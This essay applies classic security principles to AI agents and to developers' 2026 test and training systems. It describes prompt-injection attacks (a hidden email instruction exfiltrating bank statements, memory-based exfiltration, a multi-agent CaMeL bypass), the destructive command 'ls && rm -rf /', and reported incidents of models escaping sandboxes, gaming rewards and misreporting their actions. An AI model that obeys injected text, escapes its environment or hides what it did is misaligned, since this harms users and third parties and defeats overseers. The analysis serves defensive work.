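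The simplest explanation for OpenSSH's success is that its users noticed no difference. But a memory limit on qmail-local would also have been little trouble, and none of the packages that Qualys examined set one. Somebody still has to know about such a defence and take responsibility for it.

Control of the whole system also helped. Google could rebuild both sides of each boundary in Chrome and introduce Android's rules in stages. Digital had similar control over the VAX processor, VMS and its security kernel, which made the kernel project possible, but it cancelled the project because it expected too few buyers.

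Government mandates spread the features that C2 required, and most major operating systems eventually had them. But agencies complied with the 1987 policy largely by buying products they would have bought anyway. The zero trust mandate has also had uneven results, and most large agencies had incomplete plans almost two years after the civilian deadline.

A damaging incident can persuade an organization to pay for changes it had put off. Google began rebuilding its network controls after the 2009 attack. But repeated damage hasn't eliminated the kinds of software flaw that specialists have warned about for years, and criminals still exploit them. The seL4 team started work without first suffering a disaster of its own.

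A combination fits the cases better than any of the four explanations alone. Builders tended to adopt a principle when they could make the change themselves, expected to benefit, and asked little of anyone who could refuse the result. Site Isolation fits because Google did the difficult work and most users would not have noticed the extra memory use. The VAX kernel doesn't meet the last condition, since customers would have had to accept old, expensive hardware. seL4 fits only if the public agencies that funded its proofs count among those who expected to benefit. This explanation was drawn from these same cases, so they aren't an independent test of it.

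### The systems nobody wrote about

The selection of cases adds to that problem because writers study disasters and admired systems such as Multics, which Shapiro calls one of the best-documented early operating systems. Few people would write a history of an accounting program whose designer restricted its rights and whose customers never had a break-in. A secure product that sold badly may also leave no record unless, as with the VAX kernel, its developers published papers and its manager later talked to historians.

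Failures are particularly easy to overinterpret. After an attack, an investigator can nearly always find a program that had more rights than it needed. To learn how much those rights contributed, the investigator would also have to examine similar programs that escaped attack, many of which probably had excessive rights too. Das Chowdhury and colleagues studied two famous failures without such a comparison group.

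Counting every flaw in a category reduces this bias. Biggs and colleagues did this for critical Linux flaws, and Barth and colleagues for browser flaws repaired over one year. Both groups estimated what a different design would have prevented, but neither compared break-ins at organizations using the two designs, which would test more directly whether the principles reduce harm.

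## AI agent products since 2025: permissions, sandboxes and approvals

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. In 2025 companies released many more agents, with access to email, source code and web browsers. An agent needs some of the user's authority to be useful but can misuse whatever authority it gets, a problem that Saltzer and Schroeder described for borrowed software.

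### How data turns into instructions

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model sends it the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that searches a mailbox or runs a command. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next step. This continues until the model produces a final answer.

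The user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results all reach the model as one stream of text, so the model can't reliably distinguish the user's sentences from those on a web page it has fetched. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a page, email or document that an agent may read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares the problem to a buffer overflow. Processors can mark memory as data only, as Multics did, but language models have no equivalent.

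Developers train models to ignore injected instructions, which stops many attacks, but the position paper predicts that persistent attackers will keep getting through. The harm they can then do depends on the agent's tools and permissions.

### An email assistant with broad and narrow rights

Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to summarize today's messages from suppliers. Her mailbox holds 20,000 messages, of which 12 are relevant. The assistant can read all of them, send and delete mail, and open any web address. One of the 12 contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find recent bank statements and forward them to an outside address. The assistant treats this as part of its task, sends the statements, and then writes the summary. The manager notices nothing, and the assistant has stayed within its permissions at every step.

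Now suppose the software grants the assistant only the permissions the task needs. The assistant can read the 12 messages and show text to the manager, but it can't search the rest of the mailbox, send mail or contact other computers. The hidden line no longer exposes the bank statements. The attacker can still distort the summary, including what it says about the other 11 messages, so the manager should check anything important against the originals.

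The restriction also has to cover indirect routes. The position paper describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac application in which an injected instruction got into the application's long-term memory. From then on, the application sent the user's conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. Removing the assistant's "send mail" tool would not close this route if the assistant could still display images from any site.

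### CaMeL's separate plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a defense that does not depend on a model recognizing an attack. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, it uses two models, following a design by Simon Willison. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program that fixes the steps. If a manager wants a summary of some messages sent to her colleague Priya, the program fetches the messages, has a quarantined model summarize them and sends the result to Priya. The quarantined model has no tools, and an instruction hidden in a message can't add a step to the program.

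An attacker might still alter data that a legitimate step uses, such as an address that the program looks up in a message. CaMeL therefore runs the program through an interpreter that records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, a policy function checks the arguments against these records and allows or denies the call. A policy might block sending text from the manager's mailbox to anyone outside her company. These checks apply complete mediation to tool calls. The two models divide the work by privilege, much as OpenSSH's monitor and child do.

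The loss of usefulness varies greatly with the kind of work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as handling email, banking and travel, CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks while "maintaining comparable task performance", according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. On OSWorld, a benchmark for such agents, the protected version kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models.

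That gap is understandable because an ordinary computer-use agent looks at the screen after each action, whereas the privileged model has to plan for every window and error message in advance, without seeing any of them. Attackers could also use a misleading screen to make the program follow a branch already in the plan, for example one that leads to a malicious website.

Connecting several CaMeL agents can make them vulnerable to prompt injection again. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, and planted an instruction in the database. They then asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The coordinator and the database agent followed their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the planted text as part of its user's request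 and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The researchers had not configured any data policies, and a suitable one might have stopped that email. Their fix sends data to the next agent separately from the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 percent with the fix. The fix made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models. The vulnerability was rare in the benchmark, but an attacker who knows about it can target it.

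### Rules and recommendations

Meta published a much simpler test, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. It adapts Chromium's Rule of 2. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes input from untrustworthy sources;
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

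An agent that needs all three should have human supervision. The office manager's assistant had all three under its broad permissions, but only the first two under its narrow ones. Designers can apply this test without new technology, but it is coarse. An agent that reads strangers' web pages and posts on public forums passes if it has no access to private data, yet a prompt injection could still make it post lies.

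In December 2025, OWASP published a top ten list of risks for agentic applications. The first three are goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privileges. OWASP also recommends "least agency", or giving an agent no more autonomy than its task requires. This extends least privilege to cover how long a program may act without human involvement, as well as what it may access.

In May 2026 Singapore convened researchers, officials and AI companies to agree on priorities for AI safety. The resulting report, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents. It recommends that an agent's rights match its task as the task changes, and expand only with explicit authorization. It divides the work among the developer, the organization that deploys the agent and the cloud provider. The report finds wide agreement among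 governments' guidelines but acknowledges that least privilege is not yet an enforceable rule for agents. Its examples show that some companies have built suitable controls, but not how many customers use them.

### Defaults in coding and browser agents

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines six open-source agents in versions from late 2025. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The table draws on both papers and on Anthropic's account of its August change to Claude Code.

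| Agent | Period | What it could do without asking | Sandbox and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | Late 2025 | Edit files in the working folder; run commands inside the sandbox | Sandbox on by default, with no network access |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Late 2025 | Read files in the working folder; run commands on an approved list | Optional container around the whole agent |
| OpenHands | Late 2025 | Make tool calls that the model did not rate as high risk | Optional container around the whole agent |
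| ChatGPT agent mode | Mid-2026 | Act in its browser, where testers found no permission settings | Remote browser with access to the web |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | From August 2026, on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Take actions that an automated reviewer accepts | Optional sandbox |

Codex comes closest to the 1975 principles. The operating system enforces Codex's limits, so a hijacked model can't escape them just by choosing a different command. If a command needs the network or another folder, the model can request access and the user decides whether to grant it. OpenAI described the same limits on files and network access in early 2026. Gemini CLI depended more on its list of commands, and Kim and colleagues noted that setting up a container for it took significant effort.

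A list of harmless commands is hard to get right, because what follows a command's name can make it dangerous. AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent, checked only the first word of a command. It would accept `ls && rm -rf /` because `ls` only lists files, even though the rest of the line tries to delete everything on the disk. Claude Code once let `ping`, which tests a network connection, run without approval. According to the position paper, instructions hidden in a code file could make it read secret keys and then ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address would send the keys to the attacker's server.

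None of the six agents that Kim and colleagues studied tracked how untrusted data influenced later actions, and only Codex had proper access control. All six kept logs, a form of compromise recording, but none searched them automatically for signs of an attack, so the logs help only if somebody reads them. The three web agents didn't ask for approval before consequential actions such as purchases. The survey covers open-source products that change quickly, so its findings may not apply to closed products or still hold in late 2026.

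*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that many safeguards run in the wrong place. A policy checker often shares a process with the agent it restricts, and it may inspect the details of a tool call but not the other programs that the tool starts. Such a checker fails Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. Zou and colleagues promote their own operating system as the remedy.

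Michael and Roesner also found that permission settings could be misleading. The Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", it once created an email draft without asking, and the browser's records showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, they found no way within the application to withdraw access to a folder. An old session still had access when the user reopened it, a weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder had recognized in capabilities.

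ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the testers could not grant approval in advance. In agent mode, ChatGPT opened Gmail in its remote browser without the permission it needed elsewhere. Michael and Roesner could observe these products only from outside, and the vendors may have changed them since.

### The second key and the 97 percent

An approval prompt looks like separation of privilege, since the agent proposes an action and a person must approve it. The prompt adds protection only if that person examines the request.

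Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users who were repeatedly asked for approval stopped paying close attention. They could use the built-in sandbox, which needed new settings for each new capability, or turn off every check with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action and interrupts if it looks destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

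Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would approve most of them too, and the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Hyrax, a site that relays Anthropic's figures, describes a more informative test, in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent) and the classifier stopped 937 (89 percent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

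According to the same account, users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they were apparently willing to disagree when they had something substantial to review. A designer could therefore ask users to approve a plan, then run its individual commands in a sandbox without asking again.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to make the change. It says auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, and that business customers who adopted it produced about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those customers chose the feature, so they may already have differed from others. Enterprise customers and developers using Anthropic's programming interface still had to switch it on. On the other plans, users who never look at the setting now depend on the classifier, and they would bear any damage from the 11 percent it missed in the test.

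Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios it had not seen. According to the result Willison quotes, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Willison would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem, but he had predicted a disaster with coding agents in 2026. The result is encouraging, though the 720 attempts were variations on only 72 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, a true success rate of about 4 percent per scenario could still produce no successes. An attacker who studies the defence can also write scenarios that the test did not include.

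Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why a reference monitor needs more than a high average success rate. They imagine one that refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. They doubt that anyone can build provable protection on such a component, and want designers to back it with fixed checks outside the model.

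### Eleven attacks and an old list

Christodorescu and colleagues collected 11 real attacks on agents, which the 2026 position paper also uses. Both papers match each attack to the principles it violated. Control over where information may flow failed in all 11. Least privilege failed in six, complete mediation in three, and protection of the trusted computing base in two. In two others, the design made too little allowance for human error, which is close to psychological acceptability. (The position paper's discussion of the ChatGPT memory attack also blames excessive privilege, which would bring that count to seven.)

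The researchers chose these attacks as illustrations and did not compare them with agents that escaped harm, so the counts can't show how much each principle would have helped. They do suggest that least privilege is not enough by itself. The email assistant may need both to read a confidential message and to send a reply. Neither permission is excessive, but the designer still has to stop the contents of one message from ending up in another.

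Software that tracks information this way has to assume that a language model's output contains every secret in its input, because the model mixes everything it reads. After a few steps, every piece of text carries every restriction, and the agent can't send anything to anyone. ADEPT-50's automatic file classifications had earlier caused the same problem at the Pentagon.

### Rights for a task that keeps changing

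Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that the 1975 principles apply unchanged to agents and matches them to parts of his design. Under least privilege, an agent that delegates work can pass on only some of its own rights. Complete mediation covers every step of the agent's loop, from forming a plan to writing the log. Under fail-safe defaults, an action goes ahead only if every applicable check approves it. His version of separation of privilege stops an agent from combining rights that are dangerous together, for example by blocking it from sending a message outside after it has read confidential material. He also promotes compromise recording to a central requirement, with records that reveal tampering.

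Tallam tested the core of his policy engine, which made each decision in millionths of a second, but he has not yet tested the full system on working agents. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies least privilege, complete mediation and fail-safe defaults to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that outsiders write for agents. Each skill has to declare its permissions, much as an Android app does, and SkillGuard blocks anything that nobody has authorized.

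On a benchmark of malicious skills, the success rate fell from 35.3 percent to 20.7 percent for attacks that blended in with the skill's normal instructions, and from 36.7 percent to 18.0 percent for obvious attacks. The agents completed almost as many legitimate tasks as before but processed 24.7 percent more text on average. Pan and colleagues think narrower permissions would help, because permission to write files, for example, allows many harmful actions along with the useful ones.

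The main objection concerns how to choose those permissions. A program that prints payslips has one job, and an Android developer can list an app's permissions before anybody installs it. An agent has no fixed job until the user types a request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells a browser agent to open issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, and comment that the work is finished. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change. The software could start again with an empty context, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, untrusted text from the page may influence the choice of new permissions.

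It is also unclear where to enforce the policy. A browser agent works through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where the difference is visible. ceLLMate needs information from the people who run the site.

Designers cannot forbid an agent to follow all instructions it finds in data, because some are legitimate. An agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, and a GitLab issue may properly direct it to another issue. Browsers have a similar problem with scripts from other sites, but a browser can identify each script's source and confine the script. Agents often lack reliable information about where an instruction came from.

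If another model writes the policy, somebody then has to trust that model. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users control agents' permissions. Twelve reduced the work for users, eleven had formally defined policies, and twelve enforced their policies predictably, but none did all three. None included a proof that its enforcement code was correct.

The objection is therefore more to applying least privilege to general-purpose agents than to the principle itself. A company that builds an agent only to sort invoices can write the agent's permissions in advance, as Smalley and Craig did for Android's known system services. A vendor selling one agent for any task on any computer is closer to Fedora's position with its strict SELinux policy.

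## AI developers' own test and training systems in 2026

AI developers run agents on their own machines long before customers get them. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, often by running code, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Developers also test how well a new model can break into computers. They reduce its safeguards for these tests because they learn little about its abilities if it refuses to attack. In 2026, agents being tested or trained at several companies got into other people's computers.

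### Promises before 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft of the model and its use in making weapons. They included classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not cover contractors' chats until April 2026. This was a gap in complete mediation, which designers can easily overlook.

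The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before release for any model with High capability in a dangerous field. Only models at the next level, Critical, also needed them during development. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026, so the stricter rule did not cover the models that caused trouble that July.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies, lists who would decide the hard cases, mostly bodies that the companies had set up themselves, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind's safety councils.

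### Agents that reached real systems

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computers. An outside company was running the tests, and its environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of that environment. The most relevant principle is fail-safe defaults, since one mistake in the setup gave the models access nobody had meant to grant.

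Anthropic's case also bears on compromise recording. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Until then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts, so it had recorded the breaches without noticing them.

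In July, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, that was running with reduced safeguards. This is the clearest case for least common mechanism because the boundary failed in infrastructure that the models shared, and a flaw in a shared service can give every job that uses it a way out.

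Other cases came to light over the next two months. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so no network barrier failed. But least privilege would have favoured access to only the test's targets, a much narrower right than general internet access.

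OpenAI's models accessed four Australian government websites without authorization during training and testing, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). This happened in June, but OpenAI did not notify Australia until September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. The article also says that models from Google and Meta broke into other companies' systems during tests.

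On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access through a network configuration error, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A month earlier, OpenAI had described new controls designed so that a single compromised job could not reach the internet by itself. At least part of its research network evidently did not yet meet that standard.

### What stopped and what resumed

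The developers paused a good deal of work, mostly for weeks rather than months. The table draws on Anthropic's account and three from OpenAI: *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The length of the September pause comes from a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. All of this information is self-reported by the developers.

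| Developer | What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | About a month, from April | Flagged environments returned once fixed |
| OpenAI | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | Not stated; partly over by 20 July | Limited access with more monitoring |
| OpenAI | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use the internet | From July; varied by job | Restarted job by job; many Astra jobs still waiting on 18 August |
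| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Restarted; some smaller experiments still on hold |
| Anthropic | Tests of hacking ability, internal and external | Internal tests only briefly | Both running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Most RL resumed; some environments still paused on 31 August |
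| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Resumed with the internet barred |

The Hugging Face incident was only one of OpenAI's reasons for the August pause. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent.

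OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without the user's permission. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the previous version of Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed its developers' intentions. In a test modelled on the July incident, that version went after forbidden targets in none of its runs, compared with 56 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on honesty and on staying within its authority, which weakens OpenAI's earlier assurance because the previous version's good behaviour was a poor guide to how its successor would behave.

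### Changes that outlasted the pauses

Anthropic made several of its lasting changes before it knew of any incident. In April its security team started a company-wide effort because Mythos was a tempting target for attackers and staff were using far more autonomous agents. The company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default (fail-safe defaults). It cut the number of accounts with permanent access to customer data or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (least privilege). It also retired some shared services (least common mechanism) and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating, as zero trust requires.

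Anthropic acknowledges that this effort overlooked testing, especially by outsiders. It says its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, but it also calls them a failure of operational security. Both statements can be true if the failure was in how it supervised its outside testers. Anthropic now asks those testers to run hacking tests without internet access by default, to verify the configuration before every test, and to state in each prompt what the model may and may not touch. For its own tests, it built a classifier that looks for escape attempts and blocks them before they run.

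Anthropic thinks training contributed too. Some RL environments reward a model for cheating, and by spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the April freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

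To see what such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment makes the explanation plausible but does not establish what caused the real incidents, and another language model simulated the surroundings. Anthropic later said that its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

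OpenAI rebuilt more of its research network, removing potentially vulnerable shared services, cutting permanent privileges and requiring stronger isolation for any job that runs untrusted code. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the responsible course was to train frontier models without live internet access.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Before the incident, it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored all training runs that used tools. Since August it has monitored RL training and tests with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. If staff can't establish within the next 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the job. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the system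 detected a problem. Anthropic's classifier checks actions before they are carried out, which is closer to complete mediation.

A system called Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, deals with the step after that. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher's job requests an identification number from Control Room.
2. The job sends that number along whenever it wants output from a model.
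3. The software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor decides to stop the job, Control Room marks it as terminated and refuses its later requests.

If Control Room fails, every request is refused, which is a fail-safe default. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because it has fewer and more uniform routes than research code, which is scattered and changes often. Anderson gave much the same reasons for a small, unavoidable reference monitor. The check can still lag by up to 35 seconds because a cache stores earlier answers to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

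### Safety cases and the right to veto

Each job in Control Room must also have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is acceptably safe. Safety cases are also used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It described full safety cases as "aspirational" because AI systems are hard to analyse as rigorously as systems in those industries.

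Two of the proposals closely match principles from 1975. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case and any one of them could veto the training run. This is separation of privilege, although the managers all work for a company that loses time and money when a run stops. To counter that pressure, OpenAI proposed holding the managers in charge of training accountable for safety in their performance reviews.

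The other proposal is to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such storage answers Saltzer and Schroeder's main objection to compromise recording. The guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of finished models by staff and customers. OpenAI separately added an alignment test that Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company.

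### What it cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If total computing power is fixed, that activity has to shrink by about a sixth to make room for monitoring. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI spoke of "great cost" and delays to its research but did not publish a total.

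Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and stopped work on most new features. By early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. Anthropic did not give a dollar figure for these changes.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including defending computers against attack. The organizations whose systems the agents entered had no say in the tests. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

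### How much outsiders have checked

Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environment. The agents found mistakes in OpenAI's configuration and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired what it found and claimed only that no remaining route was one that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

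Independent evidence is scarcer. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, piloted a review of OpenAI's internal system. In October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the patches.

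OpenAI has since agreed to longer assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. The assessors may see source code, training data and unreleased models. This is a real improvement on relying on a company's own blog posts, but OpenAI made the agreements itself and gives each assessor only the access that OpenAI considers necessary.

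### Laws, lawsuits and an accord

ITPro interprets the assessments as a response to political pressure. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying they "support" its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. A company can satisfy the accord's call for assessment with many different designs.

Most of the laws also focus on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published an explanation of how its practices fitted that law and the European Union's code of practice. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, but only from 2028. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models.

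The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce serious risks and give the model and its infrastructure "adequate" cybersecurity. The European Commission can demand corrective measures and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Act does not prescribe a design and leaves the detail to a voluntary code.

The lawsuits could interfere more directly with training. Florida asked a court for a preliminary injunction, and its attorney general said the state's demands included a halt to new models without additional safeguards. California also sued, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. A general demand for safeguards leaves the developer to decide how to build them.

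Government purchasing has had less influence on the design of these systems. In September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Anthropic can lose a customer through a ban, but unlike the Orange Book, a ban sets no design requirements.

Some developers now want common rules, partly because pausing alone can set them back. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed initial training of new frontier models by six weeks but said the decision had nothing to do with security incidents.

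OpenAI proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model crosses an agreed level of capability. It suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist conceded that such scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.
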